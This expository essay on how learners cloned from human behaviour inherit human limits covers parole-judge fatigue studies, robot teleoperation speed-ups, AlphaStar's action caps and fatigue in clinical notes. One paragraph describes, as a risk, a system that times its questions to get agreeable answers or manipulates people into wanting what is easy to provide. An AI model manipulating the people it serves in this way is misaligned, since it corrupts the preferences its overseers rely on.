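The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a less formal version of this argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even then, he argued, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. A system that only predicts people can at best match them. To do better, it needs a model of human error that identifies which of their actions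 were mistakes, and nobody knows how to write that model. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, a roughly correct model of a bias was often good enough, but the researchers told the learner which kind of bias to look for, so their results do not remove this difficulty.

### Which verdict counts

As with the clerk, the company can test for fatigue by giving the moderator a break. Suppose the approval rate then falls back to 60%. This fits the fatigue explanation but does not rule out the other one. If hours of reading taught the moderator to take the teasing less seriously, half an hour away from the posts may undo some of that.

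The company could separate these possibilities by, for example, having some moderators spend the break reading posts without judging them, and measuring how tired everyone was. If it found that tiredness caused the whole change, it would know that rested moderators remove posts scoring between 60 and 90 and tired ones approve them, but not which to copy. Tiredness may make moderators overlook harm, or it may make them less fussy about harmless posts. To conclude that the system should remove these posts, the company has to assume that the rested verdict is the right one.

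This is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show where it enters the mathematics. To compare reward functions, a learner needs to know how probable the observed policy would be under each of them:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all possible planners and can't be calculated until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be.

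Trusting the verdict a person gives when rested seems right for moderation, since most people would rather have an alert person judge their posts, but it would be a bad general rule. Someone who buys a concert ticket in the morning and is too tired to go at eight in the evening has learned how tired they would be. An assistant that always followed the choice they made when rested would still send them to the concert.

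### Parole judges and meal breaks

Deciding which verdict counts is only worthwhile if fatigue is changing the verdicts, and that can be hard to establish. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence. It analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole (early release from prison). Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the meal.

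Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions wore the judges down, until they defaulted to the easier choice of leaving the prisoner in prison. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2, and the written verdicts were almost twice as long when the judge granted the request. Like the moderator, the judges seemed to shift towards the decision that took less work. A system that learned from their rulings might refuse a prisoner parole because the hearing was shortly before lunch.

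But Danziger and colleagues did not measure fatigue, so their explanation depends on similar cases coming up early and late in a session. They argued that the order was close to random, since it depended mainly on when lawyers arrived, and the judges knew nothing about the next case. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in a reply the same year. People involved in the hearings had told them that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.

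On these figures, approvals would fall from 35% to 15% over a session that began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones. That would look like fatigue, but the observed fall was much larger, from 65% to almost nothing. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they took lawyers into account. Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they did not report whether the decline became smaller.

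*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) uses a simulation to show that a judge who never gets tired could produce the same pattern just by managing her time. The simulated judge grants 36% of requests, hears them in random order and takes longer over those she grants. She stops for a break when the next case looks too long for the time left. With five minutes to go, 12% of the requests she would grant are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those she would refuse. She therefore grants only about 13% of the cases she can still hear. The long case she put off comes first after the break, which pushes the approval rate back up.

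This explanation requires judges to guess beforehand how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. When Glöckner removed that foresight, the decline disappeared. It came back when the analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done, and each ruling was slightly correlated with the one before.

Two of the original researchers later collected more rulings from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) found a decline from about 60% to about 30% in 804 parole decisions. Prisoners heard later in a session were less likely to have a lawyer, but 11 other characteristics hardly varied with their place in the session, and the decline remained when the researchers accounted for legal representation in several ways. They also tested predictions from Glöckner's account and found little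 support for them.

The smaller decline is easier to believe. The original decline had an effect size of 1.96 by the usual measure, while a joint experiment by 23 laboratories on whether mental effort depletes people found an effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. A prisoner's place in the session probably does affect the ruling, but nobody has shown that fatigue is the reason. Meier and colleagues mention hunger and bad mood as alternatives but do not try to separate them.

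Such mistakes also have consequences outside psychology. Supporters of automated decision tools in courts often cite the hungry judges study as proof that human judges are worse. Chatziathanasiou objects that this weak evidence makes human judges look more arbitrary than they may be, which distorts the comparison with tools that have their own biases.

### Evidence that can narrow the choice

Shuffling the moderator's queue would be a randomised experiment, like holding back a random selection of the clerk's invoices. It would show how a long shift affects the moderator's verdicts, but not which verdicts the learner should copy.

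Response times can help show whether the moderator's standard has moved. People usually take longest over close calls, so if the standard has moved from 60 to 90, the slowest decisions late in the shift should be about posts that score around 90. If the standard is still 60 and the moderator has stopped reading carefully, late decisions should be quick at every score, or still slowest around 60. Average speed is less informative, because a moderator with looser standards will also work faster, having fewer removals to explain. The judges' quick refusals are similarly ambiguous because they fit both the fatigue explanation and Glöckner's.

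The company could also ask the moderator, who may say that the last two hours are exhausting. But people do not always know what affects them. The parole board members surveyed by Danziger and colleagues were unaware that the order of cases made any difference. People's views of their own rationality can also change as they talk about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of the questions can change people's answers about their values.

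A system that chooses when to ask can also influence the answers it gets. If it does better when the moderator agrees to approve a post, it may learn to ask at the end of the shift. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme version, in which a system manipulates people into acting as if they want something easy to provide, then counts that as what they wanted.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision would help more, if it were possible. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. These aims are opposites in this hand, but both can lead her to call. If she wants the money, she has judged from her cards that she will probably win, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she has judged from his apparent confidence that she will probably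 lose. Someone who could read this reasoning could tell the aims apart, but would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

Response times and answers to questions are also behaviour, so a strange enough planner can account for them too. They are useful because people already roughly agree on what a long hesitation or a sincere "I was tired" means. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about human judgement in general. People often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

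An engineer could explicitly assume that people make the best use of their limited capacity to think. Many apparent biases would then be sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption would be extremely difficult to apply, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Narrower assumptions are easier to defend. The moderator's company could decide that a verdict counts if the moderator would stand by it when rested and with time to read the whole post. Others can then dispute that rule, and the company can see how many verdicts depend on it. Here, the rule affects 60 of the 200 posts, few enough to send to a second reviewer.

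Public rules can supply some of the assumptions. Israeli law lists what a parole judge must consider, including the offence, the prisoner's record, behaviour in prison and plans for rehabilitation. The time since the last meal break is not on the list, so a learner can treat any effect it has as an error without a theory of what judges want. The learner still cannot tell from the law whether the judges are too generous after the break or too harsh before it.

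Because a prisoner's place in the session was close to arbitrary, Meier and colleagues could use it to estimate how parole affects prisoners whose cases could have gone either way. Raising a prisoner's chance of parole by 1 percentage point lowered the chance of a return to prison by about 0.6 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2. If parole decisions are meant to reduce reoffending, this suggests that the late refusals were the mistakes. Someone who thinks prisoners should serve their full sentences as punishment would not be persuaded.

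### Whether there is an unlimited self to recover

So far we have assumed that the moderator has a standard, which fatigue might be hiding. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned the equivalent assumption in economics. Behavioural economists often treat choices as true preferences distorted by mistakes, and try to reconstruct what people would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and his co-authors call this *preference purification*. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

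In a standard example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the display. An economist who wants to help might ask whether a customer would choose cake or fruit if they made no errors. But the customer may know everything relevant about both and simply want cake more when it is in view. In that case there is no faulty reasoning to correct, and no reason to expect a perfect reasoner to ignore the display.

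The moderator may be like this customer. Even when rested, the moderator might draw the line at 60 after a stern briefing and at 75 after a funny post. Removing the tiredness would leave these other influences in place, and removing every influence might leave nobody to make the judgement. There may be no answer to what the moderator would decide without any limits, which is a deeper problem than if an answer existed but behaviour did not reveal it.

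This objection does not rule out correcting particular mistakes. If the moderator approves a threat after misreading a slang word, they will probably change the verdict once someone explains it. The correction depends on their later agreement and needs no inner agent. Many of the artifacts that a learner should drop are mistakes like this.

Some decisions also have a standard outside the person who makes them. The moderator is supposed to apply the network's rules, just as judges are supposed to apply the law, so the company can ask which verdict fits the rules better. An outside standard helps less with choices that concern only the person, such as cake or fruit. If someone's preference really depends on how the food is displayed, any "true preference" a system assigns them is invented, and it would be better to leave the choice to them.

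Infante and his co-authors therefore have a strong case against trying to recover one complete reward function from a person's behaviour, but a much weaker one against fixing errors that people themselves recognise.

### Aspirations instead of behaviour

If behaviour is a poor guide to values, developers could instead use people's stated aspirations. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI should aim for competence within fixed requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to local values only where those requirements allow. They point out that people say they want accurate answers but tend to reward answers that agree with them.

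Kazeev and Phan give an example of behaviour that comes from a limit. In surveys, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan regard this practice as a rational adaptation to institutions that work badly, not a defect of character. An AI system that learned from the practice and helped people follow it would strengthen the institutions that made it necessary.

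Preferring people's aspirations to their behaviour is another normative assumption. Kazeev and Phan state it openly and defend it by pointing out that developers can check accuracy against the world and competence against results. But what people say has artifacts too, since it is easy to endorse an ideal that requires nothing of you. Their requirements also don't settle the borderline posts, because a system could be accurate, honest and lawful with a threshold of either 60 or 90. Kazeev and Phan would probably count this as a legitimate trade-off between values, where AI can adapt to the people it serves.

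They also reject a more ambitious proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), which would align AI with what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. One of their reasons is that someone would first have to work out how to extrapolate what people want. The proposal resembles preference purification for everyone at once, so the doubts about an inner rational agent also apply to it.

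Most research on aligning AI with human values does not say what it takes values to be. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 frequently cited papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% substituted preferences for them. These figures are approximate, because pairs of readers agreed on about 75% of papers for the first figure and 86% for the second. Smart and colleagues trace the substitution to an economic theory that infers what people value from what they choose. A researcher who follows that theory assumes, usually without saying so, that people choose reasonably well.

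Smart and colleagues want the field to draw on anthropology and philosophy, including accounts in which values belong to communities and change over time. For the moderator's company, this might mean asking the network's users what counts as teasing. The users will not all agree, and some will disagree with the moderator, so the company will still have to decide whose verdicts count and from what time of day.

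## Robots and game players that inherit a demonstrator's speed and reach

Unlike the moderator's company, people who train robots rarely have to decide whose judgment counts. Almost everyone agrees on what a folded towel looks like and would rather wait five seconds for it than thirty. Engineers can therefore remove a behaviour they suspect only reflects the demonstrator's limitations, run the robot again and count how often it still succeeds.

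### Why robots copy a slow pace

Many robot demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for example with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset, while a computer records its movements. Teleoperation is slow. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that with ALOHA, a widely used two-armed system, an operator needs over 15 seconds to cut some tape and stick it on a box, and over 22 seconds to fit a velcro shoe onto a foot. A person can do either task by hand in under five seconds.

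In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed that even operators with more than 100 hours of experience struggled to move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. Operators cannot see the scene from every side or feel what the gripper touches, the robot's arm differs from theirs, and the equipment responds late. They also slow down on purpose to avoid mistakes, because robots learn less well from demonstrations that contain them (*VOLT*, 2026).

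A cloned policy keeps this pace because it also copies the operator's speed. Suppose the computer records the arm's position 15 times a second. If the operator moved the gripper 1 cm between two recordings, the policy learns to command a position 1 cm further on, and the robot carries out 15 commands a second. Where the operator paused, the policy learns to command the position the arm is already in.

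Playing the requests back faster can speed up a robot, but it can also make the robot fail more often. Guo and colleagues doubled the playback speed on 11 simulated tasks, and the success rate of one common type of policy fell from 77% to 69%. Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *SAIL*. A faster arm lags further behind its targets, so the policy sees situations that did not occur in training and makes worse requests. The policy also needs time to process each camera image, so a faster arm can run out of requests and have to stop and wait.

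Uniform acceleration also speeds up every slow movement, whatever the reason for it. An operator may move slowly because a peg barely fits its hole, or because the headset gives a poor view of the peg. The robot should copy the slowness only when the tight fit requires it. The recording shows a slow arm in both cases, so engineers need other evidence of where care is necessary.

### Finding the movements that need care

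Guo and colleagues use the variation in the demonstrations as that sign. A gripper can cross empty space by many paths, and operators take different ones, but they all do nearly the same thing when they insert a peg. To measure this, the researchers train an ordinary cloned policy on the slow demonstrations and have it generate many possible actions for each recorded moment. They then estimate the *entropy* of those actions:

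H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy is low when the possible actions are close together and high when they are spread out. A clustering program uses entropy to divide each demonstration into precise and casual stretches. The researchers then drop more moments from the casual stretches than from the precise ones and train a new policy on what remains.

In simulation, the accelerated policy was 2.1 times as fast as the original, and its success rate was 82%, up from 77%. On a real two-armed robot, the average time to sort yoghurt bottles fell from 56.8 to 20.4 seconds, and successes rose from 29 to 31 in 40 attempts. The robot also had to pick bags off a conveyor belt and scan them. When the researchers doubled the belt's speed, the original policy succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts and the accelerated one in 16. However, one policy became less reliable at placing kitchenware after the change, succeeding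 in 17 of 33 attempts instead of 19.

A faster robot can be more reliable, partly because it makes fewer decisions. Irpan (2019) notes in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that if a cloned policy has an expected error of ε at each of T steps, its total error can grow as T²ε in the worst case, because each mistake can spoil all the steps after it. Halving the number of steps would cut this bound to a quarter if every step stayed equally hard. But moving faster also makes individual steps harder, so the success rate can rise or fall.

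Entropy measures how much operators agree, which is not quite the same as how much care a movement needs. It correctly picked out an operator carefully withdrawing the gripper from a plate, which a rule based on contact between objects could miss. But a joystick that moves an arm along one axis at a time could make all operators move alike even in empty space. The interface would then lower the entropy, and the method would preserve slowness that it should remove. Averaging over several tired clerks also fails because they all have the same limit.

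Arachchige and colleagues instead train their policy to flag complicated movements, and the robot slows down for these or when the gripper is about to open or close. They also correct a less obvious artifact of teleoperation equipment, which often lets the arm follow the operator's commands loosely to make the controls comfortable. The commanded positions therefore differ from the ones the arm reaches, and a policy trained on the commands learns targets that suit a slow, loosely controlled arm. To avoid this, they train the policy on the positions the arm reached and use a stiffer controller to follow them. Training on the commanded positions instead reduced success on one precise task by 55%.

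Their headline speed-up of 4 times in simulation comes from lifting an object, which the robot always managed. On the precise task, the speed-up was only 1.18 times. The headline real-world figure of 3.2 times comes from wiping a board, where the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 9 of 10 for an ordinary policy played back fast. On each of the other six real tasks, the method succeeded more often than the fast ordinary policy, with speed-ups of about 1.8 to 2.7 times. The researchers did not include the ordinary policy at its original speed in this comparison, so it does not show how much reliability the robot lost by speeding up.

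Yuan and colleagues find out where slowness matters by trial and error. They leave the cloned policy as it is and use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible, to teach a second policy how fast to play the actions back. At each step, the reward is:

α·v^β + (1 if the robot completes the task, otherwise 0)

Here v is the speed multiplier, and α and β set how much speed is worth. On six tasks, three of them simulated, the robot worked more than 2.4 times as fast as before. When it poured almonds into a container, it opened the lid quickly, slowed down to pour and then sped up again. When it disposed of a tea bag, it grasped the swinging tag at double speed and threw the bag away at quadruple speed.

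Letting the robot try going faster and checking whether it fails is the most direct test of whether slowness is necessary, but the robot has to fail many times. Yuan and colleagues stopped training on the real robot before it had fully converged, which they think may explain the slightly lower success rates there. The robot also learns to avoid only what is counted as failure. If a few spilled almonds still count as success, training gives it no incentive to pour more slowly.

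*SpeedAug* (2025) trains a policy on demonstrations played at various speeds, then refines it with reinforcement learning. *VOLT* separates the parts of a demonstration that the robot can speed up from those, such as grasping and inserting, where it should keep the operator's pace.

### Borrowing the tempo of human hands

A person who does the task by hand faces the same tight fit as a teleoperator but doesn't have to work through a headset. Comparing the two keeps the task the same while changing the limit, as does comparing the clerk when fresh and when tired.

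In *EgoSpeedUp*, Domae and Yagi (2026) recorded 80 teleoperated demonstrations and 40 demonstrations by hand for each of two tasks. They divided every recording into four phases, such as approaching, grasping, moving and releasing. For each phase, they counted how many recorded steps the robot took for each step a person took, averaged this ratio over all the people, and sped up the robot's phase by the result. If the ratio was below 1, they left the speed unchanged.

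The ratios differed greatly between tasks. People straighten a rope by swinging it quickly, so the method set targets of about 6 times the original speed for the approach and 4.6 times for the straightening. People are careful when they move a block with a small tower on top, so the targets were lower, at about 2.1 times for the approach and 1.2 times for the later phases. These targets are still slower than the human pace, because the researchers recorded people at about 20 steps per second and the robot at about 10, so matching the number of steps lets the robot take twice as long as a person.

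They also compared several methods on the same robot, with 20 attempts at each task.

| Speed of the training demonstrations | Rope: successes and average time | Block: successes and average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20, 14.8 s | 11 of 20, 14.5 s |
| Everything 2 times as fast | 13 of 20, 8.5 s | 9 of 20, 8.0 s |
| Everything 4 times as fast | 11 of 20, 5.9 s | 5 of 20, 4.9 s |
| Set by entropy (DemoSpeedup) | 10 of 20, 6.0 s | 6 of 20, 5.3 s |
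| Set by human tempo (EgoSpeedUp) | 16 of 20, 5.6 s | 17 of 20, 12.9 s |

The times cover successful attempts only. Human tempo did best because it sped up the rope task a lot and the tower task hardly at all. The entropy method ran both tasks at 2 times the original speed in precise stretches and 4 times elsewhere, which was too fast for the tower. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose these rates for each set of demonstrations, so lower rates might have narrowed the gap. Human tempo's overall success also fell by 22.5 percentage points when it had only 5 human demonstrations to compare with instead of 40.

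Oh and colleagues need new recordings of people for every task. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, avoid this by training one model on large existing collections of demonstrations. In some demonstrations people teleoperated a robot, and in others they moved a handheld gripper. The model takes in the shape of a path, images from a wrist camera and the instruction, and predicts how fast people would move along each part of the path with each method. The researchers then keep the path of a teleoperated demonstration but replace its timing with the timing predicted for the handheld gripper.

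Pauses disappear because the new timing depends only on distance along the path. Suppose a teleoperator moves the gripper 30 cm at 10 cm per second and hesitates for two seconds, taking five seconds in all. If the model predicts a handheld pace of 15 cm per second, the retimed motion takes two seconds.

The model sped up movements near grasps and releases by a factor of 1.57, and movements in between by 1.28. Methods that look for signs of care tend to keep the demonstrator's slow speed around a grasp. According to Moon and colleagues, people holding the gripper slow down less there than teleoperators do, so some of the slowness that looked careful came from the interface. But a person holding a gripper can feel the object, and a robot that cannot may still need part of the extra time.

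In simulation, the robot did not seem to need it. On 120 tasks, the policy trained on the new timing succeeded 60.8% of the time at 2.4 times the original speed. An ordinary policy succeeded 53.0% of the time when sped up uniformly by about the same amount, and 46.2% at its original speed. The comparison with the original speed favours the faster policies because each task had a time limit, so a slow robot could fail by running out of time.

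On a real robot, the average time to stack three cups fell from 6.02 to 3.50 seconds, with 29 successes in 30 attempts at both speeds. People had demonstrated this task by hand, so the model took its pace from the quickest quarter of those demonstrations. A policy trained on that quarter alone succeeded in only 9 of 30 attempts. The slower demonstrations evidently contained useful information about how to stack cups, even though their timing was worth discarding.

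Part of the robot's reliability came from a new controller, which treats the predicted pace as a maximum and slows down where the motors could not keep up. Without a change in timing, this controller raised the ordinary policy's successes at folding a towel from 4 in 30 to 29 in 30.

### A demonstrator confined by a joystick

All these methods roughly keep the demonstrated path and change its timing, but some interfaces distort the path too. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, had people control a robot arm with a game controller that moved it along only one axis at a time. To reach a cube, a person had to move the arm sideways, then forward, then down, although it can move in all three directions at once.

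These people may be doing the task as well as the controller allows. Many methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations assume that the data includes good behaviour, and try to find it by ranking the demonstrations or filtering out noise. Here, none of the demonstrations contains the diagonal path, so the learner has to discover it.

Li and colleagues therefore ignore the demonstrator's actions and learn only how close each situation is to the goal. If a demonstration lasts T steps, the situation at step t gets this *proximity*:

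f = δ^(T − t)

With δ = 0.95, a situation 32 steps from the end has a proximity of 0.19, one 16 steps from the end has 0.44, and the goal has 1. The reward for a move is the change in proximity. The learner tries its own movements and uses reinforcement learning to collect this reward. Later rewards count for less, which favours reaching the goal sooner.

An earlier version of this method had a flaw that kept learners close to the demonstrations. To avoid giving high values to unfamiliar situations, it pushed the estimated proximity to the goal towards zero for every situation the learner visited. A learner that tried a shortcut would therefore seem to be moving away from the goal.

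Li and colleagues fix this by filling in the missing values. They run the network that estimates proximity several times with random parts switched off. If the estimates for a situation agree about as well as they do for demonstrated situations, the method trusts them. When the learner's own path leads from one trusted situation to another, the method assumes steady progress in between:

f = δ^(d₁ + (t/n)(d₂ − d₁))

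Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the goal from the two trusted situations, measured in the demonstrator's steps, and n is the number of steps the learner took between them. Suppose the demonstrator needs 32 steps and the learner finds a 24-step shortcut. Halfway along the shortcut, the formula gives a distance of 16 and a proximity of 0.44, where the earlier method would have set the target to zero. The new method still often uses zero early in training, then gradually relies more on the filled-in values. Without this gradual shift, the learner became overconfident in its first guesses and failed at a simulated picking task.

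In a test on a simulated grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, while the learner could also move diagonally. The demonstrator took 32 steps, and the shortest possible route took 24. The new method averaged 25.2 steps, and none of the other methods beat the demonstrator.

In a simulated maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the learner's acceleration and needed 264 steps on average. The new method needed about 100 steps and the earlier proximity method 113, so most of the improvement came from rewarding progress instead of copying actions. Behavioural cloning reached the goal in only 12% of attempts. A method that copied how the demonstrator's situation changed over time succeeded only 51% of the time, even though it always used accelerations that the demonstrator could not.

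For the test on a real arm, people used the one-axis controller to record 550 demonstrations in a simulator. The cloned policy took 100 seconds to pick up a cube, and the new method took 12. Li and colleagues call this 10 times faster, but it is closer to 8. The task was simple, because the cube was always in one of three places and the robot was given its exact position instead of having to find it by camera.

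The method assumes that the demonstrator's route matters only as a way of reaching the goal. Suppose someone uses a joystick to steer a full cup of coffee around a laptop. The right-angled turns may come from the joystick, but the person went around the laptop to avoid spilling coffee on it. If the learner tries going straight across and reaches the table on the other side, the method counts every point above the laptop as progress. To prevent this, an engineer would have to add a penalty for carrying coffee over electronics. Li and colleagues also note that the method needs a definite end state, so it does not suit tasks without one.

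### AlphaStar and the needless clicks

A similar question about inherited habits came up in 2019 over AlphaStar, a system that played the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Players build bases and command armies in real time, and professionals make more than 300 actions a minute, according to Scientific American. Many of those actions do nothing. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz reached his highest rate early in one match by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either any orders. Korzekwa suggests that he may have been warming up his fingers. A program doesn't need to warm up, but if it learns from replays, its training data includes this habit.

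DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games. DeepMind (2019) reported that this stage alone produced a player that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. Irpan had not expected imitation to work at all in such a long game, because small errors have so long to add up. AlphaStar then improved by playing against versions of itself, and in December 2018 it won all ten matches across two series against professionals. Critics objected that it had won through superhuman speed and precision.

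Aleksi Pietikäinen, quoted by Boing Boing, suspected that AlphaStar had learned needless clicking from the replays and could not unlearn it. A strict cap on its rate of actions would then have left it too few useful ones, so DeepMind had to relax the cap. The looser cap let AlphaStar make bursts of useful actions in battle faster than any human could.

Korzekwa's analysis of the replays supports the last part of this account. In the matches against Komincz, he found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute during five seconds of combat, and no clear case of a human doing so. But AlphaStar's bursts contained no needless clicks, whereas the fastest human bursts often did. This counts against the idea that AlphaStar could not unlearn needless clicking, although an analysis of peaks might miss such clicks in quieter moments.

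Either result is plausible. An agent with a limited number of actions should learn not to waste them, because it may need them in battle. But Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the later version of AlphaStar received a penalty whenever its choices departed from those of the imitation-trained policy. This penalty would help preserve human habits, including useless ones.

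The imitation of human games and the bursts of speed are well established. Vinyals and colleagues confirm that DeepMind placed looser limits on the December 2018 version than on the later one, and that the earlier version could see the whole map without moving a camera. Pietikäinen's suggestion that inherited clicking forced DeepMind to loosen the cap is still only a guess.

DeepMind tightened the limits before AlphaStar played online, capping it at 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar also had to move a camera around the map, and took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It still ranked above 99.8% of active human players, so it could play at a high level without the earlier bursts of actions.

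Vinyals and colleagues also tested the new cap on the version trained only by imitation, and it played no worse. This seems to count against Pietikäinen's explanation, since an agent that wasted many actions should play worse under a cap. But the cap ignored duplicates, so repeating the same click may not have used up any of the allowed actions.

There is better evidence that AlphaStar inherited other human limits. Its interface let it select any group of units anywhere on the map, which is harder for people, and aim outside the camera's view more precisely than people can. It did not seem to exploit these advantages, and Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the human data.

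Raising a limit did not always help, either. In a simplified version of the training, AlphaStar became weaker with a lower cap on actions, but also with a higher one. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that with more actions available, it may have spent its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning a variety of strategies. They had imposed the cap because the designers had balanced the game for players with human reactions.

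### Leaving the situations people demonstrated

A learner that exceeds a demonstrator's limits enters situations that the demonstrations do not cover. In a simulation by Arachchige and colleagues, a robot moved a can so fast that it accidentally threw the can out of the workspace. They also suspect that speed made wiping harder because the eraser behaves differently against the board at higher speed. Nobody had demonstrated how to handle either problem, because neither arises at the operator's pace.

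Slow movement can also provide a safety margin that nobody intended or recorded. A robot arm moving twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop with the same braking force. Suppose an operator moves a pan slowly past a glass because the headset makes distances hard to judge. The slowness also gives the operator time to stop if someone reaches for the glass, but the demonstrations won't show this benefit if nobody did so during the recordings. By the test these methods share, the robot should move faster, because the slowness comes entirely from the interface.

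The usual measurements would not reveal the loss. Most of these experiments count successes and seconds, so a pan that misses the glass by a millimetre scores as well as one that misses it by ten centimetres. Moon and colleagues' controller keeps the arm within its motors' limits, but those limits do not account for the glass or the person reaching for it. Moon and colleagues say robots working near people would need further safety checks. Engineers could raise the speed in stages and record how close the arm comes to other objects, how hard it presses on them and how much distance it would need to stop.

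## Language models that write as if they had human limits

Engineers can measure and change a robot's slow pace because a recording captures it as distances and times. Text contains no such measure of a writer's tiredness, which affects word choice and which details the writer leaves out. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of such writing, and may then write as if it had a body, a working day or limited patience.

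### How authors' limits get into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict how existing documents continue, a stage called *pre-training*. The model predicts one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training raises the probability it gives to each token the author wrote. This is behavioural cloning with the same loss as before, applied to tokens instead of the clerk's decisions about invoices.

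Documents rarely state how tired, rushed or well informed their authors were. But these things affect the wording, so a model predicts better if it picks up on them. If s is the author's state, the best possible prediction is:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(s | text so far) × P(next token | s, text so far)

The sum runs over every state the author could be in. A network need not compute it explicitly, but lowering the loss pushes its predictions towards the result.

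Suppose tired doctors wrote 15% of a hospital's notes, and a stock phrase opens 40% of their notes but only 20% of those by rested doctors. When a note opens with that phrase, the probability that a tired doctor wrote it rises from 15% to 26%, so a language model trained on the notes should assign more probability to whatever tired doctors tend to write next. One stock phrase therefore makes others more likely, even though the data doesn't label which doctors were tired. Always choosing the most probable continuation can remove one author's slips, but it keeps the habits that most authors share.

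After pre-training, developers use example conversations, ratings and other rewards to turn the model into an assistant, a stage called *post-training*. If the assistant then gives half an answer, it may be imitating human text, it may have been rewarded for short answers, or the network may be unable to do more. An engineer needs to know which, because removing text written by tired people from the training data would not help if the rewards favour short answers.

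### What tired doctors write

Language models can learn signs of fatigue only if fatigue changes what people write. *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan, 2023) looked for such changes in notes from 129,228 consecutive visits to one hospital's emergency department between 2010 and 2012.

Sixty doctors wrote the notes over 11,592 shifts. Their shifts came in clusters, so the same doctor might see one patient on the first day back and another at the end of a long run. Hsu and colleagues classed a doctor's workload as high if the doctor had worked at least five of the past seven days, including the current one, and as low if this was the doctor's first shift in seven days. The two groups saw similar patients, as far as the records show. Of 154 reasons for coming to the department, 10 differed significantly in frequency between the groups, and chance would produce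 about eight.

The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to tell the two groups' notes apart. It used features such as length, readability, types of word and *perplexity*, which is low when a language model assigns a high probability to the words in a text. On notes held back from training, it scored 60.1%, meaning that, given one note from each group, it would give the high-workload note the higher fatigue score about six times in ten. Guessing would score 50%.

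That is a weak signal, but Hsu and colleagues did not expect workload to match fatigue exactly. A doctor may sleep badly before the first shift of the week, for example. If bad sleep changes a note in the same way as a busy week, the model should detect that too, and some notes it wrongly links to a busy week may still come from a tired doctor. To check this, the researchers compared the model's scores with signs of fatigue not used in training. Scores were higher for notes written on overnight shifts, after a week of irregular starting times, and when the doctor had already seen many patients that shift.

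Busy doctors wrote more predictable notes, with fewer words such as "think" and "believe", fewer uses of "I" and more words expressing certainty. The differences were all small, and the strongest correlation with workload, for predictability, was only about .09.

Hsu and colleagues also looked at tests for heart attack. These tests are invasive and expensive, and doctors order many for patients who are very unlikely to need them. The share that come back positive, called the *yield*, therefore gives some idea of how well doctors choose whom to test. In 1,017 cases, workload by itself made no detectable difference to the yield, but the 2023 preprint reported that the yield was 17.9% lower for each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?*, an account of the version later published in *Nature Communications*,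 gives the drop as 19%.

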